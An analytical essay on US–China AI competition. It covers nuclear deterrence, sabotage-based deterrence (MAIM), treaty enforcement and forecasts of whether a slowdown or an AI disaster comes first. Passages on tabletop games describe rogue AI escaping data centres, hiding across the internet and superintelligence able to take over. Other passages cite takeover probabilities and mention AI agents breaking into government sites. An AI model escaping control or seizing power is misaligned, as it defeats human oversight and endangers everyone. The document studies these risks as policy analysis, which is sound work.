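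Taiwan complicates this because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and American rules keep the best ones from China. The less China gets from those factories, the less it would lose compared with the United States if a war stopped them. An agreement that gave both countries licensed chips from the same factories would give both a reason to keep them running.

### Nuclear forces that can no longer hide

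Nuclear deterrence works because a country can strike back after a surprise attack, using submarines and mobile launchers that the attacker couldn't find. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might help an attacker find them, or improve missile defences enough to stop the few missiles that survived.

If a country has ten missile submarines at sea, any one of which could devastate an attacker, the attacker would need to find all ten. If it has a 50% chance of locating each submarine, independently of the others, its chance of finding them all is about 0.1%. At 90% for each submarine the chance is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. A deterrent could therefore look safe for years and then weaken after a few improvements in detection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the mere impression that a rival can find the submarines might undermine deterrence. Nuclear powers would have to take ambiguous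 warnings more seriously and might keep their missiles ready to launch at short notice.

A slowdown would reduce this danger, but not remove it, by giving countries more time to hide their forces better or negotiate limits. A model that processes sonar data may need far less compute than a frontier model, and armies are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors examine their equipment. Under Plan A, developers would also build expert-level AI during the 2030s, which could do military research unless the agreement prevented it. A halt would hold back more of this work.

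### Errors, cyberattacks and fast decisions

A war could also begin without anyone planning it. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal and several American government sites by November 2026. If they next broke into a Chinese military site, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack.

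AI that advises commanders creates a related problem. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will rely on AI's recommendations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite experiments from 2024 in which language models showed worrying tendencies toward nuclear escalation. Those models are old, and the two philosophers accept that well-trained systems might make military decisions more reliable. But leaders will have less time to telephone each other if both armies make decisions faster.

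Slowing frontier AI would do little directly to prevent such incidents, because existing models can already cause them. It would give armies more time to test each generation of models before the next one replaced it. However, if neither country could build better models, their armies might compete by giving the existing ones more authority. Hotlines and rules on human control are therefore worth having with or without a slowdown.

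### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of attack to prevent an AI race. Hendrycks directs the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

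The trigger is a project that a rival believes poses an unacceptable risk, above all an attempt to dominate the world through fully automated AI research. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times as fast, they would fit a decade of development into a year. If the country running them lost control, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to stop the project either way. They could do so in increasingly violent steps:

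1. Spies learn what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt its data or models, so that training gives poor results.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centres, their cooling or their power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat could work because these projects are much easier to wreck than to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that understood this would expect to lose its investment and wouldn't start. Hendrycks and colleagues also believe that MAIM already exists, so it requires no long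 treaty negotiation.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff needs maintenance. They want governments to make clear which acts would bring which responses, put large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify those centres. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and they expect the pressure it creates to encourage both sides to accept verification. They reject a voluntary moratorium because they expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

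### Whether the threat would deter anyone

How reliable sabotage must be to deter a government from seeking dominance through AI depends on what the government could gain or lose by trying. Suppose success is worth 100 to it, being sabotaged is worth −20, and not trying is worth 0. The chance of sabotage must then be above 83% to make trying not worthwhile. If rivals also threaten a wider conflict that would lower the value of failure to −200, a chance above 33% is enough. These values are invented, but the pattern is troubling because a country that doubts its hackers can compensate by threatening a wider conflict.

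Cyberattacks may fail to stop a rival's AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even countries at war have rarely used cyberattacks to do severe damage to a chosen target. A frontier project could also use its own AI to find and fix its security weaknesses. If secret sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training something dangerous there.

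Hendrycks and colleagues reply in effect that missile strikes are probably unnecessary, and they want states to develop more ways to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects. They recommend some attacks because the damage would look like an ordinary technical failure and so avoid a diplomatic crisis. But a victim that doesn't know it was attacked will repair the fault and try again. Secret sabotage can delay a project, but it deters only governments that already know what their rivals can do.

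Another objection, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". A president who thinks the warnings about AI are a hoax may not realise how threatening his own project looks to Beijing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect any such standoff to be temporary, because algorithms improve without giant data centres. And training an AI to prevail over a hostile power may make it more inclined to seek power generally, though they admit that countries would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

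They don't conclude that deterrence is a mistake, because a race also makes nuclear war more likely and they can't say which course is more dangerous. A sabotage standoff might give governments time to cooperate, or it might make them too hostile to do so. The threat of sabotage seems more useful as a reason for two governments to sign an agreement than as a substitute for one, because the inspections that would stop the standoff from going wrong already require them to agree on a good deal.

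### Enforcing a treaty by force

The draft treaty for a halt written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also permits force against a violator, so it doesn't avoid the danger of war. It differs mainly in what has to happen before force is used.

| | Deterrence by sabotage | Draft halt treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Whatever a rival considers too dangerous | Training above fixed limits and other listed activities |
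| Main evidence | Espionage, plus any inspections that states accept | Inspections of declared sites, plus espionage and whistleblowers |
| Chance to answer an accusation | None required | 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain |
| Use of missiles or other force | After lesser sabotage fails | As a last resort |

The chance to answer matters because many alarms can be false even when intelligence is fairly accurate. Suppose a country cheats in one year out of twenty, and its rival's intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 95% of the years when it cheats and 5% of the years when it doesn't. Half of all alarms are then false, so if the rival attacked at every alarm, half of its attacks would be on an innocent country. Waiting five days for an explanation adds little risk if a covert project needs months or years to become dangerous.

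Fixed limits also have a disadvantage. A single training run slightly above the treaty's limit might be harmless, but ignoring the violation would weaken the rule. Members would therefore need penalties stronger than a complaint but milder than an air strike, such as cutting off the violator's supply of chips.

The draft treaty is much safer to enforce against a small country than against the United States or China, its two founders. If the two acted together against a third country, they would probably not end up fighting each other. But the treaty's Executive Council acts only by consensus, so it couldn't rule against either of them. If one used force against the other, it would be acting on its own decision, much as it would under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

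Plan A tries to reduce the need for force by putting each country's new data centres where the other could seize them instead of launching a missile strike on its rival's own territory. American policy is moving the other way. Trump said at a press briefing on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

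### How cooperation weakens the incentive to race

*Against racing to AGI* argues that a country shouldn't race even if it cares only about itself. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the first section and changes one payoff at a time. The table shows one country's payoffs.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
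| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Those benefits include shared safety research and less risk of war. In the last row, the dilemma has become the stag hunt described earlier.

The last change, which raises the payoff when both countries hold back, has the largest effect. In the third row, racing is at least as good as holding back whatever the other country does. In the fourth, holding back is the better choice for any government that thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do the same. If cooperation raised the payoff only from 3 to 3.5, a government would need to be more than two-thirds confident that the other would hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers not to put much weight on the particular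 numbers, but the comparison shows that the more each country gains from an agreement, the less it has to trust the other before signing.

A country's choice also changes what its rival expects. If the United States races, China has more reason to think it must race too. The two philosophers argued in 2025 that no real race to human-level AI had begun, because governments were investing little, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many of their best models. That claim is harder to defend after a year in which Washington repeatedly tightened its chip rules and Trump kept saying that whoever wins AI wins. The philosophers take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

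### Keeping growth balanced

Two countries with equally capable AI could still become very unequal if one used it to grow faster. Ordinary differences in growth rates take a long time to matter. An economy growing 5% a year gains about 21% in ten years on one growing 3%. In the earlier example from Plan A, the American economy grows 150% a year and the Chinese economy 100%, so the ratio of American to Chinese output doubles about every three years and grows roughly ninefold in ten.

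A country with nine times as many factories and robots as its rival could build far more weapons, even if both ran the same AI models. Foreseeing this, the rival would have the same reason to strike early as if it were losing an AI race. Slowing AI research without balancing industrial growth might therefore only replace one cause of war with another.

In this example, Plan A's cap of one doubling a year would restrain only the United States, because China is already growing at that rate. After ten years the American economy would be about 1,000 times its original size instead of about 9,500 times. Americans would still be extremely rich, but their government would have given up a ninefold gain relative to China. It would agree to the cap only if it thought that gain was likely to lead to war or was worth less than the rest of the deal.

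A common cap also doesn't guarantee equal growth. If China could manage only 80% a year while the United States grew at 100%, the ratio of US to Chinese output would almost triple in a decade. The countries could choose a lower cap that both could reach, or the faster one could share technology. Countries with equal economies can also build very unequal armies, so inspectors would have to look at what Plan A's monitored zones produce.

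The cap would preserve the countries' starting balance. In Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and robots and China has 20%, a ratio of 1.75 to one. Ten years of the uncapped growth in the example would raise that ratio to about 16 to one, so China would have something to gain from the cap even if it were unhappy with its share. If AI turns out to raise growth only a little, the cap would never take effect and neither country would lose anything by it.

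### What Washington and Beijing had in place by December 2026

The oldest understanding between the United States and China on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use them, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. Neither country can easily check whether the other complies, but each has its own strong reason not to let a machine start a nuclear war.

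The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Days later they announced the dialogue and incident channel described earlier, with another exchange due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the two governments were still setting up the channel, which would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident (quoted in Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Veja reported on 19 November that the channel's details were not yet settled.

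The most specific result of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was an understanding that people should always be involved in major military operations. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the understanding is known mainly from a television interview Bessent gave the day after the meeting. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems.

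TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. It could require a commander to approve every strike, or only to approve a whole operation once and leave the rest to the machines. Even approving each strike would give an officer little control if he had one minute to consider sixty targets.

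Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan suggests in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. If so, the guardrails might help with accidents but would not reduce China's fear of a decisive American advantage.

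In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The same Global Times article argues that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic yet, because China's arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. AI could make this harder to resolve. A smaller force is easier to find and destroy, so China may want more missiles before it discusses limits.

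The incident channel is probably the measure closest to being useful. It would have to work within hours, so the two governments need to decide in advance who answers, what each will disclose about a runaway system, and how they will tell a real warning from a trick. They could practise with invented incidents. Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, and preparing them requires no concession on chips or research. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but Reuters reports that they will probably also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

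## What forecasting exercises say about which path comes first

The calculation in the first section used invented probabilities for the four paths. A few groups have forecast parts of that calculation, while others have run games that simulate the arrival of advanced AI or written sets of scenarios about it. None of them asked whether a binding slowdown or an AI disaster would come first, so answering that question requires combining forecasts of separate events.

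### A workshop in the spring of 2023

In the spring of 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results. About 20 people took part, some Metaculus's professional forecasters and the rest specialists in AI or AI policy. On average five or six people answered each question, and the published figures are medians.

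Participants thought a disaster would make US limits on AI training more likely, but still improbable. They gave a 10% chance that by 2025 the United States would restrict the compute used in training runs, or 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. Their usual reason for the higher figure was that a catastrophe would win support for policies that most politicians considered too extreme.

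A moderate catastrophe meant any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led a head of state, cabinet member or national security adviser from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, but it might count if one cabinet member from those countries publicly expressed concern about it. Participants gave a moderate catastrophe an 80% chance by 2030, and gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by then.

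They also gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open about its large training runs. If these events are independent and each is as likely in one year as in any other, the moderate catastrophe would come before the treaty in about 90% of futures where at least one of the two happens. By the same calculation, the treaty would come before the death of a tenth of humanity about 90% of the time. The order therefore depends almost entirely on how much harm counts as a disaster. A disaster with mass casualties from which the world recovers falls between these two catastrophes in severity, and the workshop had no question about it.

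Participants were pessimistic about most other policies. They gave a 15% chance to limits on compute capacity by 2027, 15% to compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026, and 7% to compulsory firmware that tracks how chips are used by 2028. They were more optimistic about companies, giving a 50% chance that three of the largest would jointly commit before 2027 to constrain development or deployment. They also thought compute limits would raise the chance of more than ten frontier developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the leaders couldn't pull ahead by buying more chips. The group that discussed this still thought the limits would slow AI more than the extra competition would speed it up.

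Workshop participants also estimated how much a policy would achieve. Programmers had recently begun to wrap language models in software such as Auto-GPT, which lets a model call itself repeatedly to pursue a goal. Participants put the chance that such a system would improve its own wrapper, a limited kind of recursive self-improvement, at 90% without restrictions on these calls, 67% with restrictions, and 60% if the United States also banned the open release of powerful models. But they gave the restrictions only a 7% chance of adoption by 2027, and both policies together 5%. A 7% chance of restrictions lowers the overall chance of self-improvement only from 90% to about 88%, so the policy matters mainly if someone can make its adoption much more likely.

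Enough time has passed to check a few of these forecasts. As most participants expected, the United States had adopted no limit on training compute by early December 2026. But within six months of the forecasts, in October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, although no disaster had happened. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Participants gave only a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by 2027, but open-weight models passed that level long before then.

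The joint commitment by companies is harder to score. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't keep within limits. The promise arguably fits the question's wording, but it didn't visibly slow any of them. These cases suggest that light measures can come before a disaster but may achieve little or not last.

### What Plan A's authors expect

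Plan A recommends a verified slowdown, but its authors don't expect one to happen. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, published in summer 2026, they put the chance of their plan or something like it at 5–20%. Hamamoto, working from a supplement to the scenario as it stood in early October, reports a range of 3–15% across five of them. The first range may be higher because it includes looser versions of the plan, or the authors may have become more pessimistic.

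The same five authors give a 25–50% chance to a race at nearly full speed. The plans in between are sabotage of China (8–15%), domestic regulation that gains some time (8–25%), and a leading company that uses part of its lead to work on safety (10–20%). A national law that slowed several companies would count as a coordinated slowdown even without China, so adding the ends of the ranges for Plan A and domestic regulation gives 11–40% for a binding slowdown of either kind. This is well below the authors' combined odds for everything else.

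Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks a major deal with China is unlikely, as is anything that would make companies go much slower than their maximum speed. He thinks publishing all research is probably the least likely part of his plan. His median forecast is that AI will have taken over all AI research by the end of 2028, so he sees about an even chance that a deal signed in 2029, as in the scenario, would come too late to prevent this.

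The authors' odds don't indicate whether a disaster would come before the deal. Their 3–20% for Plan A covers both the first and second paths, because the plan could come before or after a disaster.

Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. He thinks the most likely cause is regulators approving a dangerous system that they wrongly believe is safe, especially in the deal's early years, when they have had little time to learn. The next most likely is the deal collapsing, for example because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI.

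Lifland is more pessimistic. In the supplement that Hamamoto describes, he puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 28% under Plan A, 50% under sabotage, 55% under domestic regulation, 60% if one company slows down, and 75% in a race. In 2025, Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the scenario, put the risk at 7% under a similar plan. These three people work together and have seen much the same evidence, but their highest estimate for such a plan is four times the lowest. Their definitions differ a little, but not enough to explain the gap.

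### The forecasts by path

The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, discussed in the section on pandemics, cover one kind of disaster. The table lists their latest median alongside the other forecasts. A dash means none of these exercises gives a figure.

| Path or event | What the forecast was about | Forecaster | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1: slowdown before disaster | Any binding slowdown before any disaster | – | – |
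| | US limit on training compute by 2025, no moderate catastrophe first | Metaculus workshop | 10% |
| Path 2: disaster, then slowdown | Any disaster followed by a binding slowdown | – | – |
| | US limit on training compute by 2025, after a moderate catastrophe | Metaculus workshop | 30% |
| Path 1 or 2 | US limit on compute capacity by 2027 | Metaculus workshop | 15% |
| | US–China treaty on openness about training runs by 2030 | Metaculus workshop | 16% |
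| | Plan A or something like it | Plan A's authors | 3–15% or 5–20% |
| | Domestic regulation that buys time | Plan A's authors | 8–25% |
| Path 3: disaster, no slowdown | Any disaster with no slowdown afterwards | – | – |
| Path 4: neither | No disaster and no slowdown | – | – |
| Path 3 or 4 | Race at nearly full speed | Plan A's authors | 25–50% |
| Disaster | AI disaster with mass casualties | – | – |
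| | "Moderate catastrophe" by 2030 | Metaculus workshop | 80% |
| | Human-caused epidemic in 2028, with or without AI | Forecasting Research Institute | 0.2% |
| Catastrophe | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 | Metaculus workshop | 2% |
| | Catastrophe or AI takeover under Plan A | Kokotajlo; Lifland | 15%; 28% |
| | AI takeover in a race | Lifland | 75% |

The 10% and 30% are the chances of a limit in two different situations, not the probabilities of paths 1 and 2. Calculating those would also require an estimate of how likely the moderate catastrophe was before 2025. Most of the other policies in the table are weaker than a slowdown. A treaty on openness, for instance, would still let both countries race.

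### Comparing two yearly rates

Somebody who wanted to fill the gaps could start by estimating how likely a slowdown and a disaster each are per year. Write *s* for the yearly rate of a binding slowdown and *d* for the yearly rate of a disaster. If both rates stay constant, the chance that the slowdown comes first within *T* years is

*s*/(*s* + *d*) × (1 − e^(−(*s* + *d*)*T*)).

The second part is the chance that at least one of the two happens in that time, and the first part is the slowdown's share of it. Suppose the slowdown has a rate of 3% a year and the disaster 6%, both invented numbers. Over ten years, the chance that at least one happens is 59%. The slowdown gets a third of that and the disaster two thirds, so the slowdown comes first in about 20% of cases, the disaster in 40%, and neither happens in 41%. (Rounding makes some of these totals 101%.)

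| Invented assumptions | Slowdown first | Disaster first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown 3% a year, disaster 6% | 20% | 40% | 41% |
| The same, but no slowdown is possible for two years | 15% | 42% | 43% |
| Slowdown twice as likely (6%) | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Disaster half as likely (3%) | 23% | 23% | 55% |

The second row is roughly what to expect if President Trump blocked every binding measure until his term ended in January 2029. The delay would cut the chance of an early slowdown by a quarter. The last two rows show why campaigners for a slowdown and people who work on preventing disasters can help each other. Making disasters half as likely raises the chance of an early slowdown by only three percentage points, but it lowers the chance that a disaster comes first by 17 points.

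The rate of slowdowns should also rise after a disaster. Judging loosely by the workshop's 10% and 30%, it might triple. If it rose from 3% to 9% a year in the first row's example, there would be a 20% chance of a slowdown coming first, a 15% chance of a disaster followed by a slowdown, a 24% chance of a disaster with no slowdown by the end of the ten years, and a 41% chance of neither. More than half of the slowdowns would therefore come before any disaster, even though disasters were twice as likely and tripled the rate of slowdowns. The second path is less common because it requires both a disaster and a later slowdown within the ten years.

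This counts against the claim, made to Stuart Russell by an unnamed company head, that governments would act only after a disaster. For that to be right, either the yearly chance of an early slowdown must be close to zero, not just lower than the chance of a disaster, or the disaster rate must be very high. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction of a Chernobyl-like attack in 2026 or 2027 implies a disaster rate far above 6% a year. If the rate were 50% a year, a slowdown with a 3% yearly rate would come first in only about 6% of cases.

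Constant rates are a simplification. Each new generation of models could make a disaster more likely, and elections suddenly change the chance of a law passing. The two events also share causes. A frightening increase in what AI can do would make a disaster more likely, and might persuade governments to act before one happened.

### What a more likely deal is worth

To find the total risk, we also need the chance of catastrophe on each path. Take Kokotajlo's 15% for a world with a deal, and assume 70% for a world without one. The 70% is an assumption, though it lies within the range that Lifland gives for the plans without a deal. If *p* is the chance of a deal,

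total risk = *p* × 15% + (1 − *p*) × 70%.

With a 10% chance of a deal, the total risk is 1.5% + 63%, or 64.5%. With a 20% chance, it is 3% + 56%, or 59%. So making a deal ten percentage points more likely lowers the total risk by 5.5 points.

Lifland's estimates give a smaller benefit. Weighting his figures for the plans without a deal by the midpoints of the authors' odds gives an average risk of about 65%, compared with 28% under Plan A. Moving the same ten points of probability to Plan A therefore lowers the total risk by 3.7 percentage points. That would still be a very large gain for any policy, if the estimates are anywhere near right.

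But both calculations assume that the additional worlds with a deal would be just like the ones that would have had a deal anyway. They probably wouldn't be, since worlds that reach a deal are likely to be better governed in other ways, as the first section noted. The following invented example has the same averages as before:

| Kind of world | Share of all worlds | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
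| Careful governments, deal | 10% | 15% |
| Careful governments, no deal | 20% | 35% |
| Careless governments, no deal | 70% | 80% |

The average risk without a deal is again 70%, and the total risk is still 64.5%. Suppose campaigners win a deal in half of the careful worlds that would have lacked one. The risk in those worlds falls from 35% to 15%, so the total falls by only two points instead of 5.5. If they won the deal in careless worlds instead and it worked just as well there, the total would fall by 6.5 points, but careless governments would probably also be careless about inspections.

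The workshop's forecasts have a similar problem. Participants gave a 7% chance to restrictions on self-calling models, and a 5% chance to those restrictions combined with a ban on open release, so most scenarios with the restrictions also include the ban. Taken literally, their numbers imply that the chance of self-improvement would be about 85% with the restrictions alone, compared with the 67% they gave for all scenarios with restrictions. Treating 67% as the chance under the restrictions alone would greatly overestimate that policy's effect.

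The error can also go the other way. Governments might sign a deal only when AI had become so dangerous that they had no choice. Worlds with a deal would then have been more dangerous than average to begin with, so comparing them with the rest would understate how much the deal helped.

### What happens when people play it out

In tabletop exercises, players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems, and decide what each would do. By July 2026 Kokotajlo's team had run about 100. Most began a few months before AI takes over AI research and covered roughly a year in six or seven turns. About ten instead began with the United States and China having informally agreed to try something like Plan A, and the players had to work out the details.

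In the ordinary games, as Kokotajlo described them to 80,000 Hours, the countries race, the American companies race one another, and the president struggles with the companies for control. Other countries are slow to notice what is happening, and the public is angry but achieves little. By the end, superintelligent AI usually exists and could take over if it wanted to. In one game, the AI systems of several companies warned that they couldn't align the next generation and recommended a pause, but the players acting as CEOs told them to go faster.

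In the games, national leaders often reversed course after a specific incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and cooperated to shut everything down, but usually too late. At the end of three or four games, the world had agreed to shut AI down and rebuild it slowly, but the United States or China was still running a small secret project, and the rogue AI that had prompted the agreement was hiding on computers around the internet. Those games ran out of time before anyone found out who would win.

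Games that began with an agreement went much better on average, but a few still failed. In about two of these, governments limited compute without monitoring how developers used it. Researchers made little progress on alignment because few could work with the models, and after a couple of years a new American government removed the limits. Developers then raced to superintelligence and lost control of it. In another game, the AI was aligned, but the American president used it to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

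An incident can frighten leaders into agreeing, but these results are a warning that if AI is already this capable when it happens, the agreement may come too late to contain the danger. The two failed games also illustrate a weakness of slowdowns that only restrict compute.

But the games can't show how likely any of this is. Most start too late for an early slowdown, and the rest assume that governments have already agreed in principle, so none of them tests whether governments would agree. The organisers choose the starting point, and the player who acts as the AI decides whether it is aligned. Four games out of 100 with both a rogue AI and a treaty therefore don't mean a 4% chance of that outcome. Other role-playing games about an AI race, such as Intelligence Rising, can't give probabilities either, for much the same reasons.

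### Stories without odds

Some groups describe several contrasting futures and deliberately don't assign them probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, and says that estimating their likelihood is outside its scope. The futures can overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. They also leave out any action by the British government, because officials are supposed to use them to test policies.

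In one of the five scenarios, international standards keep AI mostly secure while it continues to improve. In another, progress accelerates, companies neglect safety because they are racing, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The writers could therefore imagine cooperation without a disaster, but the two scenarios don't indicate how likely they thought it was.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considered giving odds for its five scenarios but decided against it. Its researchers began with nine yes-or-no questions, including whether at least 20 countries, among them the United States and China, would adopt binding limits on AI development. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, they discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest and revised the results with the help of 20 experts. They left out futures in which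 powerful open-weight models cause no great harm. They said they did this because misuse matters more for policy, not because harmless use is unlikely. A reader who counted the disasters in these scenarios would therefore overestimate how common disasters are.

The scenarios are more useful for showing how a disaster could lead to a slowdown. In "Diplomacy", a major AI incident around the end of 2027 sharply slows the growth of training runs. In one ending, AI then progresses cautiously under licences, while in the other, competition restarts the race. Both endings follow the same incident, which illustrates that a slowdown after a disaster may not last.

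*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of the scenarios, describes another in which a research collective has broken the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model by December 2027. Uncensored versions soon spread online, and hackers use them for automated attacks that overwhelm shops, transport companies and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China quickly ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The bans leave most of the problem unsolved, because companies may still build such models and keep them private. These companies also make money selling protection against the attacks. By the first section's definitions, this is a disaster with no slowdown, despite the new laws.

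In a more hopeful story from the 2023 workshop, terrorists use AI in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, mixing real secrets with convincing forgeries. Resignations, several suicides and an assassination follow. In response, the United States leads a treaty against training runs above roughly 10²⁸ FLOP, and China joins to keep its access to chips. The story seems believable, perhaps because the few people who die are politicians. Like the Cuban missile crisis, the scandal frightens leaders personally but leaves them able to act.

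People tend to find a story more convincing as it gains detail, even though added detail makes it less likely. If a story needs ten things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says his team accepted this trade-off when it wrote a detailed scenario, because specific claims are less likely to come true than vague ones but give people something definite to examine.

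### How far to trust the numbers

The workshop's medians come from very few people. With six answers, the median is the average of the middle two, so one person changing their mind can move it noticeably. Aldred warns that the figures have only low to moderate resilience, meaning that further evidence or discussion could easily change them. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. If the 80% chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 were spread evenly over the years, the chance of one before 2025 would be nearly 30%. Combined with the 10% and 30% above, that would make a limit on compute about 16% likely by 2025, slightly more than the 15% that participants gave for 2027. The questions may not have been about exactly the same kind of limit, but small gaps are also to be expected when different people answer different questions.

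The participants weren't representative of informed opinion either. A nonprofit that wanted a pause helped run the workshop, and Plan A evaluates a plan that it recommends. This matters most for estimates of the risk without a deal. Someone who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology might put that risk at 2%, and making a deal ten percentage points more likely could then lower the total risk by at most 0.2 points. The case for a deal would have to rest on preventing smaller harms, and the deal's drawbacks would matter much more.

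Some of the exercises also share people. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts that the Centre for Future Generations consulted, and the Centre's researchers drew on *AI 2027* for their compute estimates. So when several exercises show an incident leading to an agreement, the similarity partly reflects one small community's expectations. It is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had reached the same result separately.

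The clearest result is that even people who strongly favour an international deal think it probably won't happen. They have no obvious reason to understate its chances, since pessimism makes it harder to recruit supporters. The workshop and the games also support the claim that a disaster would make a slowdown more likely, though neither gives a reliable estimate of how much.

A new panel could fill most of the gaps by forecasting three things: the yearly chance that both the United States and China adopt binding limits on training, the yearly chance that AI causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and the chance that both countries adopt such limits within two years of such an event. The panel would need dozens of people with different views of AI, and clear rules for deciding whether AI had caused the deaths. Because these events are so rare, researchers would learn little about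 them from one or two years of results, so the panel should also forecast smaller steps, such as a vote in Congress on limits to training or a joint inspection of a data centre.
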